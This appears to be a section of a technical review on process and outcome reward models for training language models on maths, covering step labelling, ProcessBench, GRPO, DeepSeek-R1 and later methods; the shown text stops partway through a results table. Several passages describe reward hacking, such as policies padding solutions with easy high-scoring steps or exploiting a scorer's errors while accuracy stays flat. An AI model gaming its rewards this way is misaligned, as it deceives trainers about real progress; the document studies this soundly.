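A language model that solves a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning line by line before answering. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) treats this as a multi-step decision task. The state is the problem plus the lines written so far, the action is the next line, and the language model is the policy. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

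Unlike the courier's lock, this environment has no randomness of its own, because adding a line to a text always gives the same longer text. But the model can write almost any line, so its possible actions are too many to list in a table, and a learned model has to estimate their values.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. The meaning of a PRM's scores depends on its training labels. Human labelers usually judge whether a step is correct, while automatic methods usually estimate the step's value, which is how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Correctness and value can differ, because a model may recover from an incorrect step or fail to reach the right answer after a correct one.

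### Steps labelled by people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model (ORM) needed no annotators, since a program could check final answers against the correct ones.

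Uesato and colleagues had a model with 70 billion parameters write 96 solutions to each test problem. They chose the answer by majority vote or, when they used a reward model, by a vote weighted in proportion to each solution's score. They also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

| Training of the solver | Selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
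|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Training on final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as training on full solutions, but more faulty reasoning. In one example, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in 2 days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

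The PRM and the ORM performed almost equally well. The small difference in wrong steps means little, because the PRM's 3.5% becomes 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if only one did. Although the ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, its step-by-step predictions agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer itself, and they cautioned that this might not hold outside maths.

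*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024, first released in 2023) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers used GPT-4 as the base model and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of it, the researchers chose solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM, because each was certain to contain a step that the PRM had misjudged. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

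Lightman and colleagues compared whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Using the lowest step score instead can change which solution ranks higher. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 has a product of about 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. One with three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.80 has a product of about 0.78 and a minimum of 0.80. The shorter solution therefore ranks higher by product, and the longer one by minimum. In practice the two methods performed almost equally, solving 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

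These figures come from selecting one of 1,860 finished solutions to each of 500 test problems. The ORM reached 72.4% and majority voting 69.6%. Lightman and colleagues kept the solver fixed and did no reinforcement learning. Their result is evidence that a PRM can pick out better solutions, but it does not show that a policy learns more from step rewards.

The PRM and the ORM had also trained on different solutions. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM to label them in place of people. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. They suggested that Uesato and colleagues had seen little difference because they had so few step labels. Outcome labels leave a reward model with its own credit assignment problem, since it has to work out where each wrong solution went wrong, whereas a step label gives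 the location directly. (Both groups also favoured step feedback for safety reasons.)

Both benchmarks have since become too easy to show much difference between reward models. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, scores 93.8% on GSM8K and 80.1% on MATH with a majority vote over eight solutions. At least one of the eight is right on 97.2% and 89.0% of problems, so even a perfect reward model choosing among them could add only 3.4 and 8.9 points.

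### Labels from the model's own continuations

Human labels were expensive, so researchers began to generate labels by letting a model finish partial solutions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 8 continuations from each step and compared their final answers with the known one. A step's *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and its *hard label* is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. If 6 of the 8 succeed, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

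The soft label estimates the step's value. For a courier that has just taken the key, the true value is 0.8, and 8 continuations would most often give 0.75 or 0.875. So few continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true value is 0.75.

Neither label shows whether a step is correct. Continuations from the line about "2 days in a day" could easily all end in 12, which would give it a soft and a hard label of 1. A model may also correct a mistake in a later step. If it recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of 8 continuations succeeds, making the hard label 1, with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. A correct step can also get a hard label of 0. If the model succeeds from a correct step on a hard problem only 5% of the time, all 8 continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

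With 4 continuations, the wrong step in this example has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1, and more continuations raise that chance. Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. When their strongest model wrote the continuations, hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 per step and less accurate with more. Soft labels came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well.

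The labels worked well enough for selecting solutions. Given 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, the Math-Shepherd PRM chose a correct one for 44.5% of MATH problems, against 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also outperformed a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attributed this to their dataset being four times as large, and to PRM800K containing GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of the models they were testing.

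*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first mistake in a solution without testing every step. Suppose that the first mistake in a 16-step solution is at step 11. The program writes 8 continuations after step 8, and some succeed, so it searches the second half. It then tests after steps 12, 10 and 11, and finds that continuations succeed after step 10 but not after step 11. This takes 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to test all 16 steps. The search may still go into the wrong half if the model can recover from a wrong step.

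OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches them for further mistakes. It starts with wrong solutions that branch off from promising states, since these contain errors the model should have avoided. For the same amount of computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as testing every step. In this study, PRMs trained on soft labels judged 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels.

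Luo and colleagues report that their method raised Gemini Pro's score on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. However, a majority vote over 64 solutions scored 67.2% without the PRM, so the PRM contributed 2.2 points. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and using one trained on the Math-Shepherd data gave 67.2%.

### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

Scoring steps by value also gives high scores to steps that contribute nothing. Once the courier has the key, its value is 0.8 both before and after it walks down the left aisle, so a value-based PRM gives that walk the same high score as taking the key.

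In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that a step's score should be its advantage, which is the change in the chance of success. This matters in *beam search*, where a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance from 0.55 to 0.50, and another raises a different solution's chance from 0.25 to 0.45. If there is room for only one, ranking by value (the chance of success after the step) keeps the first solution, even though it just got worse. Setlur and colleagues add advantage to value, so that the search also explores solutions that are improving.

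A chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call the policy that does so the *prover*, μ, and the policy they want to improve the *base policy*, π. In training, the credit for a step is

Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a)

where α sets the weight of the progress term. If the prover is the base policy itself, this equals (1 + α)Q^π(s,a) − αV^π(s). The last term depends only on the state, so it acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. What remains is the ordinary credit from final answers, multiplied by a constant.

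A different prover can add information only if its success depends on the step. If the courier's prover can pick any lock, it always succeeds, so taking the key makes no progress. Taking the key also makes no progress if the prover cannot open the lock even with the key, because it never succeeds.

One way to build a suitable prover is to let the base policy make K attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table compares a bad step, which leaves p at 0.05, with a good one, which leaves p at 0.20.

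| Attempts K | Success after bad step | Success after good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.590 | 0.405 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

The good step stands out when K is moderate but not when K is large. Setlur and colleagues also found in experiments that the best provers had K above 1 but not too large. A prover weaker than the base policy could also help if it distinguished between the base policy's steps and broadly agreed with that policy about which were better.

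Progress has the form of a potential-based shaping reward, with Φ(s) = V^μ(s) and no discount. Over a whole solution, it adds up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success. If each step also got credit for all later progress, its total would reduce to the final result minus a baseline. Setlur and colleagues instead credit a step only with its own progress, which lets the prover influence what the policy learns. But the 1999 theorem then no longer guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a step that helps the prover but not the base policy still earns a bonus.

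Setlur and colleagues trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict progress, and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation, beam search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM. The two methods differ in both the score and the search procedure, so the gain does not come from the progress score alone. They also reported gains from using the verifiers in reinforcement learning, where earlier automatic PRMs had added only 1–2% over ORMs.

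### Can a PRM find the mistake?

A PRM can select a solution with the right answer without finding errors, and solutions like the one about face masks count as successes. ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tests error-finding directly. A model reads a solution and identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores 0.

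Early PRMs did badly on this test. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports the benchmark's main finding, that existing PRMs usually failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step. Scores collected by Fan and colleagues show how much the source of the labels matters. The models in the first two rows share the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

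| PRM and its labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Math-Shepherd (continuations) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| 7B, PRM800K (people) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| 72B, Qwen team (continuations and a stronger model) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Math-Shepherd's continuation-based labels had produced a better PRM than PRM800K for selecting solutions, but here the PRM trained on them scores about half as high on average. The gap is widest on the hardest problems, where it finds hardly any errors.

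Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team investigated the cause in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They found that PRMs trained on labels from continuations performed worse than PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. They attributed this to the labels' dependence on the model that writes the continuations, which can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. They then kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of their 860,000 samples passed. A PRM trained on these samples did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

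When Zhang and colleagues used the same three PRMs to select finished solutions, the results differed only marginally. Much of the earlier evidence for PRMs had come from this kind of selection test, which cannot measure how accurate their step scores are.

### Models that reason before they score

Most of these PRMs score each step without explaining the score. A *generative PRM* writes an analysis first. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 model by Zhao and colleagues that gives a rationale for each step before labeling the step correct or incorrect, so its output identifies the error as well as scoring the step. On ProcessBench, GenPRM with 32 billion parameters averages 77.6, close to the Qwen team's much larger PRM. ThinkPRM, a generative model with 14 billion parameters, averages 59.1, so writing an analysis doesn't guarantee accuracy.

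Both learned from strong language models' analyses, which their developers filtered using continuations or human labels. Fan and colleagues trained without step labels in a method called TIPS. A language model reads a problem and a candidate solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then judges whether the answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if this final judgment is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the labels it gave the steps.

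Training uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward. If 6 of 8 judgments of the same solution are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and each incorrect one −0.75. Every word of a response gets the same advantage, including the step labels. The step scorer therefore learns from episode-level credit, which PRMs were supposed to improve on.

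It can work because checking the steps is a good way to judge the answer, as Uesato and colleagues had suspected of their ORM. Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information that the written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

D is the correct verdict on the whole solution, and R is what the model has computed before it starts to write. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the verdict at that point. H_b(Pₑ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Pₑ, the model's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known. If the three terms are 1, 0.47 (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.

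This guarantee is weak because a verdict has only two possible values, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or finding that there is none, can take up to log₂11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether TIPS locates errors.

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. One of them, the "thinking" version, writes longer reasoning.

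| Model | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before TIPS | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after TIPS | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before TIPS | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after TIPS | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted as a judge | 79.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 |

The thinking version scored higher than every trained PRM in the comparison, although these used different base models and data. TIPS improved the instruct version's score by 13.9 points when it could write out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels without any. Better problem-solving is unlikely to explain the gain, because the same model's ProcessBench score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8, when Fan and colleagues trained it to solve maths problems instead of judging solutions.

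The explanations were less reliable than the labels. Two annotators examined 60 solutions judged by the instruct version. The instruct version located the first error correctly in 47 and also explained the error correctly in 38 of those.

The large improvement in finding errors made little difference to answer selection. Across five benchmarks, the thinking version chose a correct answer from eight solutions 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards. A perfect selector would have reached 78.1%.

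TIPS can also improve the final verdict without improving the step labels. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdict accuracy rose quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may learn a shortcut for predicting that a solution is wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model that had already learned to write long reasoning improved on both measures. On tasks where agents use tools, the average gains were smaller, between 2.5 and 5.4 points, partly because an agent may fail by leaving out a necessary action.

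Even an accurate PRM only predicts whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such predictions with checks by a program, and mentions recent work that uses formal verification tools to train step scorers. The distinction matters most when a policy trains against the scores, because the policy can learn to exploit the PRM's systematic errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes.

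## The return to rewarding only the final answer, 2024 to 2026

A program that compares the final answer with a known one is harder for a policy to exploit than a process reward model. By early 2025, the language model DeepSeek-R1 had learned to solve hard maths problems mainly through such checks. Its training returned to episode-level credit, which gives every word of a solution the same share of the result. Researchers have since disagreed about how much this simplification impairs learning.

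### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a cheaper form of PPO. PPO's critic is typically another neural network about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because a language model usually receives its only reward at the last token (a word or part of a word), while the critic has to predict value at every token. GRPO has no critic. For each question, the policy writes G attempts, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G, and every token of attempt i gets the credit

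Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The mean plays the part of the baseline in REINFORCE, with a fresh estimate for each question. The policy then adjusts its parameters to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βD

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in attempt i, and ρᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. Clipping removes any incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which keeps each update small. D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy of the model, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

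The two divisions have side effects. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a credit of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, whereas if eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. Dividing by the length means that each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 1,000-token one.

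### Five courier runs

Suppose the courier robot makes five runs and opens the door in two of them. The mean reward is 0.4, so, before scaling, every decision in a successful run gets +0.6 and every decision in a failed run gets −0.4.

| Run | Key | Aisle | Door | Credit for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taken | Left | Opens | +0.6 |
| 2 | Taken | Right | Opens | +0.6 |
| 3 | Taken | Left | Lock jams | −0.4 |
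| 4 | Skipped | Left | Stays shut | −0.4 |
| 5 | Skipped | Right | Stays shut | −0.4 |

Taking the key averages (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4)/3 ≈ +0.27 and skipping it averages −0.4, so the update makes the robot more likely to take the key. But the left aisle averages −0.07 and the right aisle +0.1, so the update also nudges the robot towards the right aisle for no good reason. In run 3, the update penalizes the robot for taking the key, although that was the correct choice and the lock jammed by chance.

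These errors cancel over many runs. If the mean is fixed at 0.4, choosing either aisle gets an average credit of 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, and taking the key gets 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.4, its true advantage. (In practice, the group's mean includes the run being scored, which shrinks the average credit by a fifth in groups of five but doesn't change its sign.) The aisle's credit still varies from run to run, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, whereas an exact critic would give it 0 every time.

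A language model makes far more decisions than the courier. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) says a typical solution takes about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for the shorter solutions.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

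*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested the limits of this approximation. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without any human-written examples of reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct answers or code that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common answer from several attempts was used. The model also learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although it received no rewards for individual reasoning steps.

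An outcome reward does not measure how readable the reasoning is, and R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also difficult. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* extends the objection to learned outcome rewards, and DeepSeek used neither kind for reasoning tasks.

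DeepSeek used learned rewards to make R1 more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on a preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking. This is indirect evidence about step-level rewards, because these learned rewards modeled human preferences. R1-Zero is stronger evidence that a large base model can learn from outcome rewards when a program can check the answers. But there was no matching run with step rewards, so it is unclear whether finer credit assignment would have made training faster or better.

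### Padding a solution to earn more

A model can hack step scores by adding easy steps that score above average, because training sums the scores. *DeepSeekMath* described a version of GRPO for process reward models. It subtracts the group's average step score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and credits every token with the sum of the results from its own step onwards. A step that scores above average therefore raises the credit of every token before it. If the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a sentence that restates the problem and scores 0.9 adds (0.9 − 0.7)/0.2 = +1 to the credit of every earlier token.

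The incentive to add steps is stronger when raw step scores are summed. Step scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025), so every additional step increases the total. A solution with nine steps scored 0.9 and one wrong step scored 0.1 has a total of 8.2. Five padding steps scored 0.9 raise it to 12.7, while a correct solution with five steps scored 0.9 totals only 4.5.

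Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called PURE, which values a partial solution by the lowest of its future step scores instead of their sum. The lowest score in the example is 0.1 with or without the padding, and the short correct solution now scores higher, at 0.9. But a single mistakenly low score can give a good solution a low value, and removing a step can never lower the minimum, which creates an incentive to write fewer steps. Correct steps before the error also receive its value of 0.1.

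A policy can also exploit step scores without padding its solutions. *VeriGate* describes methods that combine a solution's step scores into one number, often their minimum or product. Adding steps cannot raise either. But when the researchers trained a policy directly on aggregated scores, the scores rose while the rate of correct answers stayed flat.

### Are step scores potential-based shaping?

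If step scores were potential-based shaping rewards, they could not change which policy is best, and padding would add no reward. Suppose a process reward model scores a problem at 0.4 before the solution starts. The first step raises the score to 0.6, a padding step leaves it at 0.6, and the last step raises it to 0.8. The table compares three ways to reward these steps, with no discounting and excluding the reward for the final answer.

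| Reward | First step | Padding | Last step | End of solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Change in score | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Change in score, with 0 at the end | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Only the last row meets the conditions of the theorem. Its total is −0.4 for every solution to this problem, so it cannot change how the solutions rank. In the middle row, padding earns nothing, but the total still depends on the final score, so a policy can gain by ending in a state that the model overrates. With raw scores, a policy can gain both by padding and by reaching states that the model overrates.

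The condition at the end matters more for a language model than it did for the courier. The model's state is the whole text so far, so one can write any step rewards as changes in a potential by using their running total as the potential. For raw scores, that total differs from one finished solution to the next, so the guarantee does not hold.

GRPO learns nothing from step scores that meet the theorem's conditions if it compares only the total scores of attempts. The scores can help only if the algorithm also uses when each one arrives within an attempt. Setlur and colleagues used this timing, but gave up the theorem's guarantee.

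### The case that outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Similarly, a shopper with enough different receipts can work out the price of each item from the totals. But the polynomial factor can be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 2,500 for a 50-step solution. The coverage assumption is also hardest to meet on problems that the policy almost never solves.

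In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argued that GRPO already contains step-level credit. Their proof concerns attempts that begin with the same tokens. Three of the five courier runs begin by taking the key, and GRPO gives this shared decision a combined credit of 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If a process reward model instead scored the decision by the average result of those three runs, 2/3, each run would get 0.267 after subtracting the group's mean of 0.4, again totalling 0.8. Since the decision and its probability are the same in all three runs, the two methods produce identical updates. In effect, the runs serve as each other's continuations, like the continuations Math-Shepherd generates to label a step.

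The proof assumes that the policy uses each batch for a single update and that the average weights all tokens in the group equally. Common GRPO software averages this way, but the original formula averages within each attempt first.

Attempts in a group also have to share beginnings. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that at least two attempts shared a beginning in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. This is an easy test to pass, since one shared opening word is enough. A more informative measure, the proportion of tokens inside shared beginnings, rose sharply as accuracy levelled off.

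The theorem is a limited argument against finer credit because it is an identity. The hidden step scores are the uniform credit written another way, so they contain the same noise. Once an attempt departs from all the others, its remaining tokens receive only the outcome, and two attempts that take the same step in different words count as different. The hidden scores also measure value instead of progress. After taking the key, run 2 is the only one to go right, and its walk down the aisle gets the full +0.6.

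Sullivan and Koller used their analysis to look for a flaw in GRPO. In one example, three of six attempts share a beginning and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The attempts with the shared beginning average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes that beginning less likely, even though it led to the best attempt. Since three attempts contain it, the update counts this penalty three times. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it.

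This reduces the penalty without removing it. The update also no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, because common and rare beginnings now get equal weight. In an artificial task built around the flaw, where a small model chose left or right four times, λ-GRPO found the best path more often in all six settings. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for two models trained with and without the penalty for drifting.

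| Model and penalty β | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, β = 0 | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, β = 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, β = 0 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, β = 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The largest gain is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training. Both models are small and were trained on a single dataset, and the margin of error for the Qwen model on the AIME benchmark alone is about 9 points. The results suggest that how GRPO weights shared beginnings can matter, but they do not show that its hidden step scores make other forms of credit assignment unnecessary.

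### Finer credit from restarts and outcome labels

A training method can assign finer credit without a process reward model by restarting the policy partway through a solution. In *VinePPO* (2025), Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with such restarts. Sullivan and Koller describe the restarts as estimating value from the outcomes of sampled continuations. A step's credit is the change in estimated value from before the step to after it. The estimate uses no learned scorer whose errors the policy could exploit.

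If the courier robot ran eight continuations each from the start, after the choice about the key and after the aisle, taking the key would receive an average credit of +0.4, even in a run where the lock jams. The variance of the aisle's credit would fall from 0.24 to 0.02. But the continuations contain as many decisions as 16 ordinary runs. If the robot made those runs instead, averaging the aisle's credit over them and the original run would reduce the variance to 0.24/17 ≈ 0.014. Any comparison between restarts and GRPO therefore has to hold the amount of generated text constant.

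The compute required grows quickly with the length of the solution. For a solution of 20,000 tokens in 50 steps, sampling eight continuations from each step would produce 400 continuations. At an average of about 10,000 tokens each, they would total about 4 million tokens, 200 times the length of the solution.

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), avoids both restarts and step labels. It uses a second language model, π_φ, and compares the probability it gives each token with that of a fixed reference model:

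rₜ = β log[π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the whole solution is right. With β = 0.05, a token with probability 0.6 under π_φ and 0.3 under the reference model gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035. The reward model can keep learning from the policy's new attempts, since it needs only their outcomes. This addresses DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, but it's still difficult to know which step mattered, because an outcome label constrains only the total reward and many divisions of credit have the same total. The rewards also fail the test for shaping, because they add up to a learned prediction of whether the solution is right instead of a constant.

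### Step rewards in a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process rewards, outcome rewards and weighted averages of the two in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, using five attempts per question. Their process reward is the proportion of steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

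| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward did better by 10 points, but a small amount of it did worse than none. Palandye and colleagues attribute the second result to conflicting signals. The formula reduces all the step checks to one number per attempt. If GRPO gives that number to every token, as it normally does, correct and wrong steps in the same attempt get the same credit. In that case, the experiment shows the benefit of a more informative reward for the whole attempt, but doesn't test whether credit should vary between steps.

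Part of the benefit may come from avoiding ties. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, all five attempts fail with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Their outcome rewards are then equal, so every advantage is 0, but the attempts will usually differ in how many steps match the reference. The process reward requires written reference solutions, while the outcome reward needs only the answers.

The effect on the reasoning is less favourable than the accuracy suggests. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 60% for the mixture with a weight of 0.9 on process. The process-trained model tended to write too many steps and to contradict itself. Palandye and colleagues conclude that process rewards improve the validity of the steps, but their figures support this only for the mixture.

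### When every attempt fails

Ties are a general weakness of GRPO. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts get the same result with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.02 and G = 16, this is about 72%, almost always because every attempt fails. When all attempts tie, only the penalty for drifting still affects the policy. *VeriGate* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

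VeriGate uses a process reward model only when every attempt in a group fails. For each step, it adds up the step scores from there to the end of the attempt, subtracts the group's average of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. When a group contains both successes and failures, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO. After training on MATH, average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion, relative to baselines that included ordinary GRPO.

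In the comparison, VeriGate has information that ordinary GRPO lacks. One of its scorers is a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than the policy. The method also relies on step scores where they are least reliable. VeriGate reports that these scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores.

They prove that the credit stays the same if all the sums for a problem shift by the same amount or grow in the same proportion. This rules out one kind of hacking, but padding changes the sums in one attempt and leaves the others alone. The sums also favour early steps. If every attempt has four steps and each step scores 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so the first two steps get positive credit and the last two negative credit, even though the scorer rated them all the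 same. (*DeepSeekMath*'s version avoids this by subtracting the average before adding up.)

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, repaired failed attempts instead of scoring them. In their set of incorrect solutions, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, so penalizing every step equally would discourage at least 50 sound steps along with the bad one. In their method, intervention training, the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution to find the first error, then writes one replacement step. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate the attempt up to the error, followed by the replacement.

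Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. They had the model continue from different points and measured how often it succeeded.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the first error | 0.071% | 29 |
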